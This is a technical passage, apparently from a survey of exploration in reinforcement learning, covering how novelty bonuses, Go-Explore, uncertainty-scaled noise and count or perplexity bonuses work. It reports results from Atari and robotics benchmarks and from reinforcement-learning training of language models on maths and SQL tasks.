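In tasks with many steps, bonuses add up along the whole route, and designers usually find the bonus weight $\beta$ by trial and error. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a search over two learning algorithms and two game environments. The best weight in one environment was 0.0025 for both algorithms, while in the other it was 0.005 for one algorithm and 0.001 for the other. These results come from only one training run per setting. An intermediate weight can work best. *Measuring Empowerment from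 Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) tested weights of 3, 10 and 30 for a bonus based on the agent's influence over its surroundings. On a task with a cube, 10 worked best and 3 barely helped, while on a maze task all three weights beat having no bonus.

A published value of $\beta$ is of little use with a different bonus, learner or reward scale. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) tuned several bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, all with Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. The best $\beta$ was 0.1 for pseudo-counts from a neural density model, 0.0005 for pseudo-counts from a simpler density model, and 0.00005 for RND. The first two values differ by a factor of 200, although both methods use the same bonus formula. Bellemare and colleagues had used 0.05 with the simpler density model and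 a weaker learner.

### How a bonus changes the task

The policy that maximises $r + \beta b$ may perform badly on the task itself. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while watching a flickering screen gives a bonus of $\beta b = 0.02$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever has a return of $0.02/(1 - 0.99) = 2$, so the policy that maximises the sum never goes to the goal.

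A bonus that fades, such as one based on lifelong counts, does less lasting damage than an episodic bonus or a prediction-error bonus that noise keeps high. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one.

One kind of extra reward is safe to add. Malegaonkar and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which says that an added term is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form

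$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes, so no route gains an advantage. Any reward the agent gains by entering a state is subtracted when it leaves. Novelty bonuses such as E3B and NovelD reward the agent for entering a state but subtract nothing when it leaves, so they may give some routes an advantage.

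The bonus also changes while the agent learns. At $\beta = 1$, aisle D's score drops from 1.30 to 0.747 in four trips. In a task with many steps, the values of the aisles that lead to D still include D's old bonus, and the agent needs more training to correct them. Until then, it keeps heading for D even though the bonus there has dropped.

### Returning before exploring

A bonus can also run out before the agent has finished exploring a promising region. Suppose the warehouse has two long wings. The robot explores part of the left wing, then happens to enter the right wing and follows the bonuses there to the end. It has already used up the bonuses near the entrance to the left wing, so none remain to draw it back to where it left off. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this problem *detachment*.

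*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, *derailment*. Most agents explore by adding randomness to every action, and on a long route this randomness can stop them from getting back to the place they are meant to explore from.

Their algorithm, also called Go-Explore, deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It groups similar situations into *cells*, which in the Atari experiments are shrunken game images. For each cell it stores the best sequence of actions that leads there. It then repeats three steps:

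1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way, for example by reloading a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions, and add any new cells to the archive.

The stored sequences work only if the game responds exactly as before, so a further phase uses the best ones as demonstrations to train a policy that can handle randomness.

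Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under the same rules. On Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the average human score. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells using game-specific information, such as the room number and the player's position, the Montezuma's Revenge average rose to more than 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

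Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only for success. Both methods used the same cells. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, while the agent with the bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. The agent received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. They attribute this to derailment.

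Reloading a saved state gives Go-Explore a large advantage that a real warehouse robot wouldn't have. One version of the algorithm instead learns a policy for returning to the chosen cell. Sotirchos and colleagues object that Go-Explore also relies heavily on hand-made rules about which states are interesting. Their method picks subgoals by familiarity instead.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *When to Go, and When to Explore*, isolated the benefit of exploring after the agent returns to an earlier state by switching this exploration on and off within one algorithm. On a range of small grid worlds, exploring after a return improved performance more than tuning the ordinary exploration settings did. Letting the agent decide when to do so, and for how long, helped further.

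### Fading, scaling and separating the bonus

Designers who keep the bonus can reduce its side effects. The simplest way is to lower $\beta$ over time so that the agent ends up training on the task reward alone, but it is hard to choose how fast. If $\beta$ starts at 1 and halves every 500 deliveries, it falls below 0.42 after about 620 deliveries, and a new aisle that opens after that won't get a second visit if the first goes poorly, as it did for aisle D. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that research on bonuses has not settled how the weight should change during training, and uses artificial evolution to search for schedules.

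Normalisation keeps the bonus on a steady scale. *Adventurer* (2025) does this with running averages $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$b = \frac{B - \mu(B) + \mu(r)}{\sigma(B)}$$

where $B$ is the raw novelty score and $r$ the task reward. Suppose raw scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the task reward averages 0.1. A state with a raw score of 6 gets a bonus of $(6 - 4 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05$. A state with a score of 2 gets $-0.95$, so the agent is now penalised for visiting a familiar place.

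Normalisation can also cancel the natural fading of the bonus. If every raw score later shrinks to a tenth of its old value, the first state's bonus becomes $(0.6 - 0.4 + 0.1)/0.2 = 1.5$. The bonus has risen even though the state is now much more familiar, so a designer who normalises this way also needs to lower $\beta$. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that normalising and clipping make training more stable but do not measure whether the bonus helps with the task.

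Another remedy is to keep separate estimates for the two rewards. *Adventurer* learns one *advantage* (how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state) for the task reward and another for the bonus, then combines them using $\beta$. Suppose turning right has a task advantage of −0.2 and a bonus advantage of 0.5. The total is 0.05 at $\beta = 0.5$ and −0.05 at $\beta = 0.3$, so lowering $\beta$ reverses the agent's preference without requiring it to relearn either estimate. Separate estimates make the bonus easier to adjust, but it can still distort behaviour because the policy trains on the combined advantage.

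### Sampling a plausible value instead

An agent can also explore without a bonus by using *Thompson sampling*, which means randomly choosing an estimate that fits its data and acting on it. Bootstrapped DQN does this by picking one of its ten value estimates at random and following it for a whole episode.

Suppose single deliveries in each of the four aisles vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The uncertainty in an aisle's average is then $0.3/\sqrt{\text{visits}}$, or 0.015 for aisle A and 0.3 for aisle D. Before each delivery, the robot draws a plausible value for each aisle from a normal distribution with that spread and takes the aisle with the highest draw. It picks aisle D about 9% of the time. After ten trips to D that average 0.30, the chance of picking it is below one in 10,000.

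Every draw is a guess about the task reward, so the method adds nothing to the reward and has no $\beta$ to tune. But like $\beta$, the assumed spread affects how much the robot explores. If the designer sets it too low, the robot will rarely try aisle D.

*Noisy Networks*, another method without a bonus, adds random noise to a network's weights and adjusts the amount of noise during training. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the workshop version of Ali Taïga and colleagues' study, suggests that this method did well across games because it still optimises the true reward.

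### Bonuses across the Atari games

By 2019 researchers had reported increasingly high scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they had used different learners and amounts of training. To test how much the exploration bonuses contributed, Ali Taïga and colleagues trained the same learner with each bonus for 200 million frames. The baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action on a small share of steps.

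On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. RND and both kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND, the newer method, did no better. On six other games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and on Gravitar they did worse. Across 60 games, they raised some scores and lowered about as many others. Noisy Networks were the only method to improve on ε-greedy overall.

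These average scores after 50 million frames show how uneven the effects were:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (simpler model) | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 62 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games to test whether tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the bonuses too strong for other games, but scores outside those five did not improve. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the difficult games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Some scores even fell, possibly because the bonus had become too small to give the agent much reason to explore.

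They suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of a bonus's benefit, because it replays rare, informative experiences more often and so lets the agent learn from an event without seeking it out again. The workshop version acknowledges that the comparison used RND's bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to its performance. The study is therefore stronger evidence against expecting a bonus to help everywhere than against any complete system that includes one.

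### When the task reward already teaches enough

In an August 2026 study, Malegaonkar and colleagues held the bonus fixed while varying the task, the reward and the agent's memory, and found that the same bonus had three different effects. They tested E3B, NovelD and no bonus with six network types, five of which had memory, and trained each combination ten times with $\beta = 0.03$.

On the invisible-path task, the E3B bonus widened the gap between networks because only those with stronger memory could retain what they found. Increasing the bonus weight $\beta$ tenfold raised the success rate of RetNet, one of the stronger networks, from 30% to 48%. The older GRU's rate fell from 18% to 13%, so a larger bonus couldn't make up for weak memory.

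Another task required the agent to find an object near the start, remember it, and later use it to choose between two turns. Without a bonus, three of the networks chose correctly about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With E3B, they chose correctly 91% to 98% of the time. Here the bonus narrowed the gap, because the agent had only one fact to remember once it had found the object.

In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat them in reverse order. The agent could not affect what it saw, and neither bonus made much difference.

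Further experiments changed the reward on the invisible-path task. With a reward for each step of progress, E3B mostly hurt performance, though NovelD raised one network's success rate from 67% to 82%. With a tiny reward for stepping back onto known tiles instead, agents without a bonus succeeded at most 7% of the time, and E3B brought the two strongest networks back up to 55% and 62%. Both rewards were frequent, but only the reward for progress helped agents learn what they had to remember, so the frequency of rewards is a poor guide to whether a task needs a bonus.

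A small penalty for each false step had an even stronger effect. The best policy stayed the same, but without a bonus every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents learned to stay on known safe tiles. Either bonus got the stronger networks exploring again. NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step, so a bonus can help even when it is smaller than the penalty for exploring.

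### Setting randomness by uncertainty

Instead of adding uncertainty to the reward, an agent can use it to decide how far to depart from its current policy. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, call their version ADEU. The agent draws its action $a$ from a distribution centred on the policy's choice:

$$a \sim D\big(\pi(s),\, g(f(s))\big)$$

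Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy recommends, $f(s)$ is any uncertainty signal, and $g$ converts that signal into the spread of the agent's actions. The spread is small in familiar states, where the agent does roughly what it has learned, and grows in unfamiliar states so that the agent tries more varied actions.

The balance between exploration and known rewards matters when an agent must take a long sequence of correct actions to reach unexplored states. An agent that acts at random on 1% of steps has about a one in 23,000 chance ($0.99^{1000}$) of completing a 1,000-step route without a random action. An exploration bonus can instead draw the agent off the route towards unfamiliar states along the way.

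Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested this on a frozen lake of 1,500 by 1,500 squares, with a single safe path to the goal and rewards that grow along it. ADEU and an agent with a count-based bonus used the same visit counts, so the test compared two ways of using one signal. ADEU averaged 88,854 points over training, while the bonus agent averaged 393. An agent that added an ensemble's uncertainty to its action values also learned the path, but it took 16,800 episodes, compared with 4,515 for ADEU. The lake suits ADEU because the right strategy is to follow the known path to its end and explore there.

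A broader test used six simulated bodies that have to move or stand up. The table gives the average reward during training over 15 runs:

| Task | Constant noise | Noise set by RND | Noise set by value ensemble | RND as a bonus | Value ensemble as a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 413 | 1 | 355 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 | 10 | 245 |
| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 | −3 | 32 |
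| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 | −2,658 | 585 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 | 85 | 89 |
| Humanoid Standup | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 | 55,211 | 54,928 |

Both signals worked better on every task when used to set the noise than when used as a bonus. But the RND formula adds the bonus to the task reward at full weight ($\beta = 1$), and a smaller weight might have done much better.

Some of ADEU's gain over the constant-noise agent may come from having less noise overall. ADEU's noise level was 0.2 times a sigmoid function of the uncertainty. The sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 1 when uncertainty is positive, so the noise level ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, while the constant-noise agent always used 0.2.

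ADEU can also explore less where mistakes are costly, by dividing the uncertainty by the expected cost. On a lake with forbidden squares, this version averaged no violations per episode, against 0.55 for the agent with a count-based bonus. However, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis had already taught the ADEU agents a safe policy near those squares. Caution also had a price, as the average reward fell from 59,865 for ordinary ADEU to 19,255. (Exploration that can do irreversible harm needs more than a noise setting.)

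### Protecting skills a robot already has

Randomness can also damage a policy that works. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, September 2026) studies further training of a pretrained robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. The training uses reinforcement learning on seven simulated tasks at once. Such training can wipe out the robot's skill at one task while its average success still looks good. If the robot never succeeds at a task, the policy gets no reward from which to relearn it.

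Their controller sets the noise at every step from two yes-or-no judgements. A state counts as novel if its RND score is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the running average, which would be roughly the top tenth of a normal distribution. The robot counts as failing if its estimated value is unusually low or if five value estimates disagree unusually strongly. Together these give four noise levels:

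| | Failing | Competent |
|---|---|---|
| Novel state | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Familiar state | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The robot explores most when it faces a new problem it can't solve, and least when it already knows what to do. It is debatable how much it should explore in a familiar state where it fails. One of the project's design documents specified little exploration noise there, because more might destroy what skill the robot has. Another specified a moderate amount, which the controller uses.

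Yardımcı and Çoğurcu compared the controller to a fixed noise level of 0.25 and to noise chosen by a network that trains alongside the policy. They trained with each method three times. They counted a task as lost if its success rate over the last five evaluations was below half its starting rate.

| Noise | Tasks lost out of 7, by run | Overall success rate, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0, 0, 0 | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% |
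| Fixed | 4, 1, 0 | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% |
| Learned | 4, 6, 5 | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% |

The starting policy succeeded 64.8% of the time, so no method improved on it. The controller kept the robot's skills through further training but didn't add to them.

Less noise overall doesn't seem to explain the result. The controller's noise averaged between 0.235 and 0.244 in the logged runs, close to the fixed level. It was about 0.28 on the three tasks the robot was worst at and 0.18 on the three it was best at, even though the controller never received a task label. With a lower fixed level of 0.15, the robot lost no tasks in one run and two in another.

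The evidence is weak because each method was run only three times. An exact test comparing how many controller and fixed-noise runs lost at least one task gives $p = 0.40$. Even if every run of one method and none of the other had lost a task, the test would give only $p = 0.10$. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of adapting noise to the state from that of changing it over time. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tried the controller on eight other benchmark tasks with different policies, it showed no reliable advantage over fixed noise and did worse on two of them.

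## Rewarding novelty when training language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning face a version of the same exploration problem. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known solution. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Each action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), the state is the text so far, and the only reward comes at the end of the attempt.

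GRPO, a widely used training method, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it has to find a correct answer by chance before training can reinforce it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, notes that an early mistake can spoil a chain of reasoning, which makes correct answers rarer on long problems.

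### Why attempts grow alike

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by geometry in 3%. In eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of producing at least one algebraic solution and a 22% chance of producing at least one geometric solution. Training therefore reinforces algebra more often, so algebra becomes more common in the next round and geometry gradually disappears.

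The usual measure of this loss is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model with 7 billion parameters, for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

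They attribute the fall to how training weight is distributed across problems. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has an estimated $p$ of 1/8, which already puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. By the end of training, 64% of the weight was on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight.

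The narrowing also spreads to problems the model has never solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the attempts a model made during training with an equal number from the *base model* it started from. The model in training solved questions faster at first but solved fewer overall. It also tried fewer different answers than the base model did on the questions it hadn't solved. GRPO makes no direct update on those questions, so the loss of variety must have carried over from updates on the solved ones, which change the same network.

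### What can count as new in a text

A novelty bonus could counteract this, but it needs a definition of novelty for text. The most literal state to count is the partial answer, but partial answers almost never repeat word for word, so nearly every count would be 1.

Song and colleagues found that final answers do repeat, with the base model giving fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. Counting final answers is easy, but it treats two unrelated derivations of the same answer as identical, and it only suits tasks with short answers.

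The model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text, lie in between. Similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so a bonus can generalise from one text to another. How well this works depends on the representation. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) used SimHash to group embeddings of whole answers, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring groups, and the counts barely distinguished them. *ExTra* (2026) avoids grouping by measuring distances between sentence embeddings directly.

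A novelty bonus can also reward nonsense. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found that training became unstable when wrong answers could earn a novelty bonus, because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". This resembles the problem of a noisy television with a remote control, since a language model can produce unfamiliar text at any time.

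### MERCI: estimating counts with coin flips

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, developed a method called MERCI that estimates how often the model has been in a similar state. For each visit to a state, MERCI draws a random label of 20 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A network trains to predict the label from the state's hidden representation. Because the labels are random, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the labels that state has received. For one of the 20 numbers, with values $c_1, \dots, c_n$ over $n$ visits, the expected square of the average is

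$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n^2} \times n = \frac{1}{n}$$

When the sum of $n$ flips is squared, the products of different flips average to zero, which leaves $n$ squares that each equal 1. If the flips over four visits are +1, +1, −1 and +1, their average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, which is one over the number of visits. Two +1s and two −1s would have given zero, so MERCI averages the squares over all 20 numbers. Even then, the estimate after four visits has a standard error of about 27%.

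The network is a second copy of the language model with a small predictor on top. Zhang and colleagues first train it on the base model's answers so that its early bonuses don't misdirect training.

MERCI then combines the estimates along an answer. The uncertainty in a state's average reward, measured as a variance, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Choosing a token simply adds it to the text, so the next state is never in doubt. Only the rewards are uncertain, and the variances of independent errors add up:

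$$\text{uncertainty of the whole answer} = \sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{n_t}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the estimated count at token $t$. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, the result is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Adding the 100 standard deviations instead would give 100, which is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably partly correlated, so the true value may be between 10 and 100.

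In practice, MERCI also divides the sum by the length of the answer before taking the square root. The 100-token answer then scores 1 instead of 10, and an answer doesn't score higher just for being longer.

### Keeping the bonus small

MERCI limits the bonus in four steps:

1. In each answer, keep only the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty, and drop any that don't form a run of several in a row.
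2. Remove tokens that have nothing to do with the problem, such as repetition, rare characters and needless program code.
3. Compare the answer's bonus with those of the other attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations, and set it to zero if it is below average.
4. Add the result, $E$, to the advantage $A$ from GRPO, but never by more than half the size of $A$:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \min\left(A + \beta E,\; A + \tfrac{1}{2}|A|\right)$$

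The bonus weight $\beta$ rises to 0.4 over the first ten training steps and then falls gradually, reaching 0.04 by step 200.

Suppose an attempt in the group with two correct attempts out of eight has $E = 1.5$, and $\beta$ is 0.4. If the attempt is correct, its advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.33. If it is wrong, the bonus without the cap would raise its advantage from −0.58 to just above zero. The cap stops the rise at −0.29, so training still discourages the wrong answer, but half as strongly.

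MERCI also adds no bonus when all eight attempts fail, because the cap is then zero. On these problems, where new approaches would be most useful, the bonus can help only indirectly, through what the model learns from other problems.

### What MERCI gained

Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for maths and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for writing database queries. AIME is a hard maths competition with 30 problems a year, and Spider is a set of queries for databases unlike those in training. The figures are percentages.

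| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | GRPO + MERCI | DAPO | DAPO + MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 10.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 31.9 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Spider | 1 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Spider | 16 | 94.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

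Across six maths benchmarks, MERCI raised average single-attempt accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO. The gains with many attempts look larger, but the increase from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025 means three more problems solved. On two easier benchmarks, MERCI slightly lowered the score with many attempts.

The Spider results are less encouraging. GRPO lowered the model's score with 16 attempts by almost 12 points, and MERCI recovered fewer than three of those points.

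Removing the filter for irrelevant tokens lowered the maths average from 42.2% to 38.9%, below GRPO without a bonus. Summing standard deviations instead of variances lowered it only to 41.9%, so the theory behind the square root made little practical difference here.

### Bonuses from the model's own doubt

Dai and colleagues' method, CDE, needs no separate counting network. One version uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable an answer was under the model that wrote it. For an answer with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$ to a question $q$, the bonus is

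$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

$B$ is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. With the bonus, correct answers get the most encouragement when the model gave them a low probability, and wrong answers get the heaviest penalty when it gave them a high probability.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average on four maths benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain depended on the schedule for the bonus weight. A constant weight left the average at 48.2%, while the best schedule kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly.

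Perplexity is only a rough measure of missing knowledge, because it is also high when a familiar step can be worded in many equally good ways. A useful side effect of the perplexity bonus was that the model stayed less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference gradually disappeared.

CDE's other version makes several value estimates, as bootstrapped DQN does with its heads, and uses their disagreement as the bonus. The average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but barely changed with two. The disagreement shrank during training and was lower on training problems than on new ones, as expected if it tracks familiarity.

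### Bonuses for rare answers and unusual representations

Song and colleagues started with a standard count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given a particular final answer to a question. This helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve its test results. A count bonus is designed for uncertain rewards, but a wrong maths answer stays wrong, and the bonus still rewards the model for repeating it.

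Subtracting a constant fixed much of this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version improved test results on both models tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base.

They also tried penalising answers that repeat within the current group of attempts. On unsolved questions, the model then gave 5.4 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. The two bonuses correspond to lifelong and episodic counts. The model solved more questions during training with the lifelong bonus, but gave more varied answers at the end of training with the episodic one.

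Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, averaged the hidden states over each answer and applied an elliptical bonus like E3B's, comparing each answer only with the others in its group. They first tested the bonus without training, using it to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. With a 14-billion-parameter model, on most tasks this roughly halved the number of answers they had to check before finding a correct one. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did no better or did worse, probably because its hidden states were less informative. The method also failed on answers sampled with so much randomness that they became incoherent.

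Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct trained with the bonus scored as high on AIME 2024 with 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model did with 256. The bonus also prevented the usual drop below the base model's score when the number of attempts, $k$, is large, but it slightly reduced single-attempt accuracy.

Unlike MERCI, most of these bonuses still act when every attempt fails:

| Bonus | What has to be unusual | Compared with | Effect when every attempt fails |
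|---|---|---|---|
| MERCI | Hidden states along the answer | Earlier answers in training | None |
| CDE, perplexity | The wording | The model's current predictions | Favours unusual answers, up to a cap |
| Song and colleagues | The final answer | Earlier attempts at the question, or the current group | Favours rare answers |
| Tuyls and colleagues | The average hidden state | The current group | Favours unusual answers |

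### When the bonus does harm

Punjwani and Goldblum report the clearest negative result. They added an RND bonus to DAPO for correct answers only and averaged the scores across five maths benchmarks. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@64, in percent.

| Model | Base | DAPO | DAPO + novelty | Separate explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 / 73.8 | 45.6 / 74.6 | 45.1 / 74.4 | 51.8 / 83.0 |
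| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 / 79.9 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 66.5 / 87.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 / 56.5 | 29.6 / 60.1 | 29.2 / 59.2 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The bonus made DAPO slightly worse on both measures for all three models. It made the wording of the answers more varied but apparently did little to vary the mathematics. The trained model also scored lower than the base model on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. A reward for maths doesn't measure these abilities, so it can't correct the decline.

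Their remedy is to explore with a separate model. This explorer trains with the novelty bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct answer to each problem. A second model, the student, learns from up to 500 of these answers and then trains on correctness alone. After four such rounds, the student beat even a DAPO run with four times as many steps. Some of this gain may come from the filtering, since on AIME 2024 a student that learned from unfiltered answers scored slightly below plain DAPO.

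This result doesn't directly contradict MERCI's. MERCI filters its bonus heavily and reduces it over time, while Punjwani and Goldblum kept the weight of their DAPO bonus fixed. Their Qwen3 models had also already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, so they may have had less to gain. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also takes a cautious approach. It rewards only correct answers and measures their novelty against a frozen copy of the starting model, so the baseline doesn't change during training.

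### New abilities or better odds

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts can, in a sense, already solve it. Training that raises the rate to one in two makes the model far more useful but may not teach it anything new. Researchers call this *sharpening*. To test for it, they give the trained model and the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves about as many problems, training has mostly raised the odds of solutions the base model could already produce.

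Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 and concluded that RLVR doesn't extend reasoning beyond the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes part of the loss to problems that the base model solved only occasionally and the trained model no longer solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers the model produces, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

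The opposing evidence includes gains on individual problems, which a falling total can hide. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) also cites work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer training keeps the trained model ahead of the base model.

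Sharpening alone can let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a long solution is the product of the chances of its steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so its pass@256 is about 0.15%. If training raises each step to 70%, pass@256 rises to 99.9%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

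Training may expand a model's abilities more on tasks that require several searches. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, without a novelty bonus. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. This is suggestive at best, because on maths problems without the tool the same model gained three and lost three. Adding 100 questions with two independent searches brings the total for search questions to ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

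Pass@k also has weaknesses. When k is large, a model can find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a model that gives more varied answers is more likely to get lucky. Chen and colleagues also found that some pass@1 gains come from learning to present the answer in the form the checker expects.

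The main evidence that novelty bonuses widen the range of problems a model can solve is that some models trained with them outscore the base model at large $k$. MERCI scored above the base model on AIME but well below it on Spider. Tuyls and colleagues also report that their trained model wrote answers to which the base model assigned low probability, whereas GRPO's answers became more typical of the base model. Improbable answers are a sign of exploration, but they don't necessarily reflect a new ability.

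A bonus may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues' own method gives most of the training weight to problems the model hasn't solved. Starting from the same model as MERCI, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, though with different training data and more lenient scoring than MERCI used. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that other researchers train on pass@k directly.

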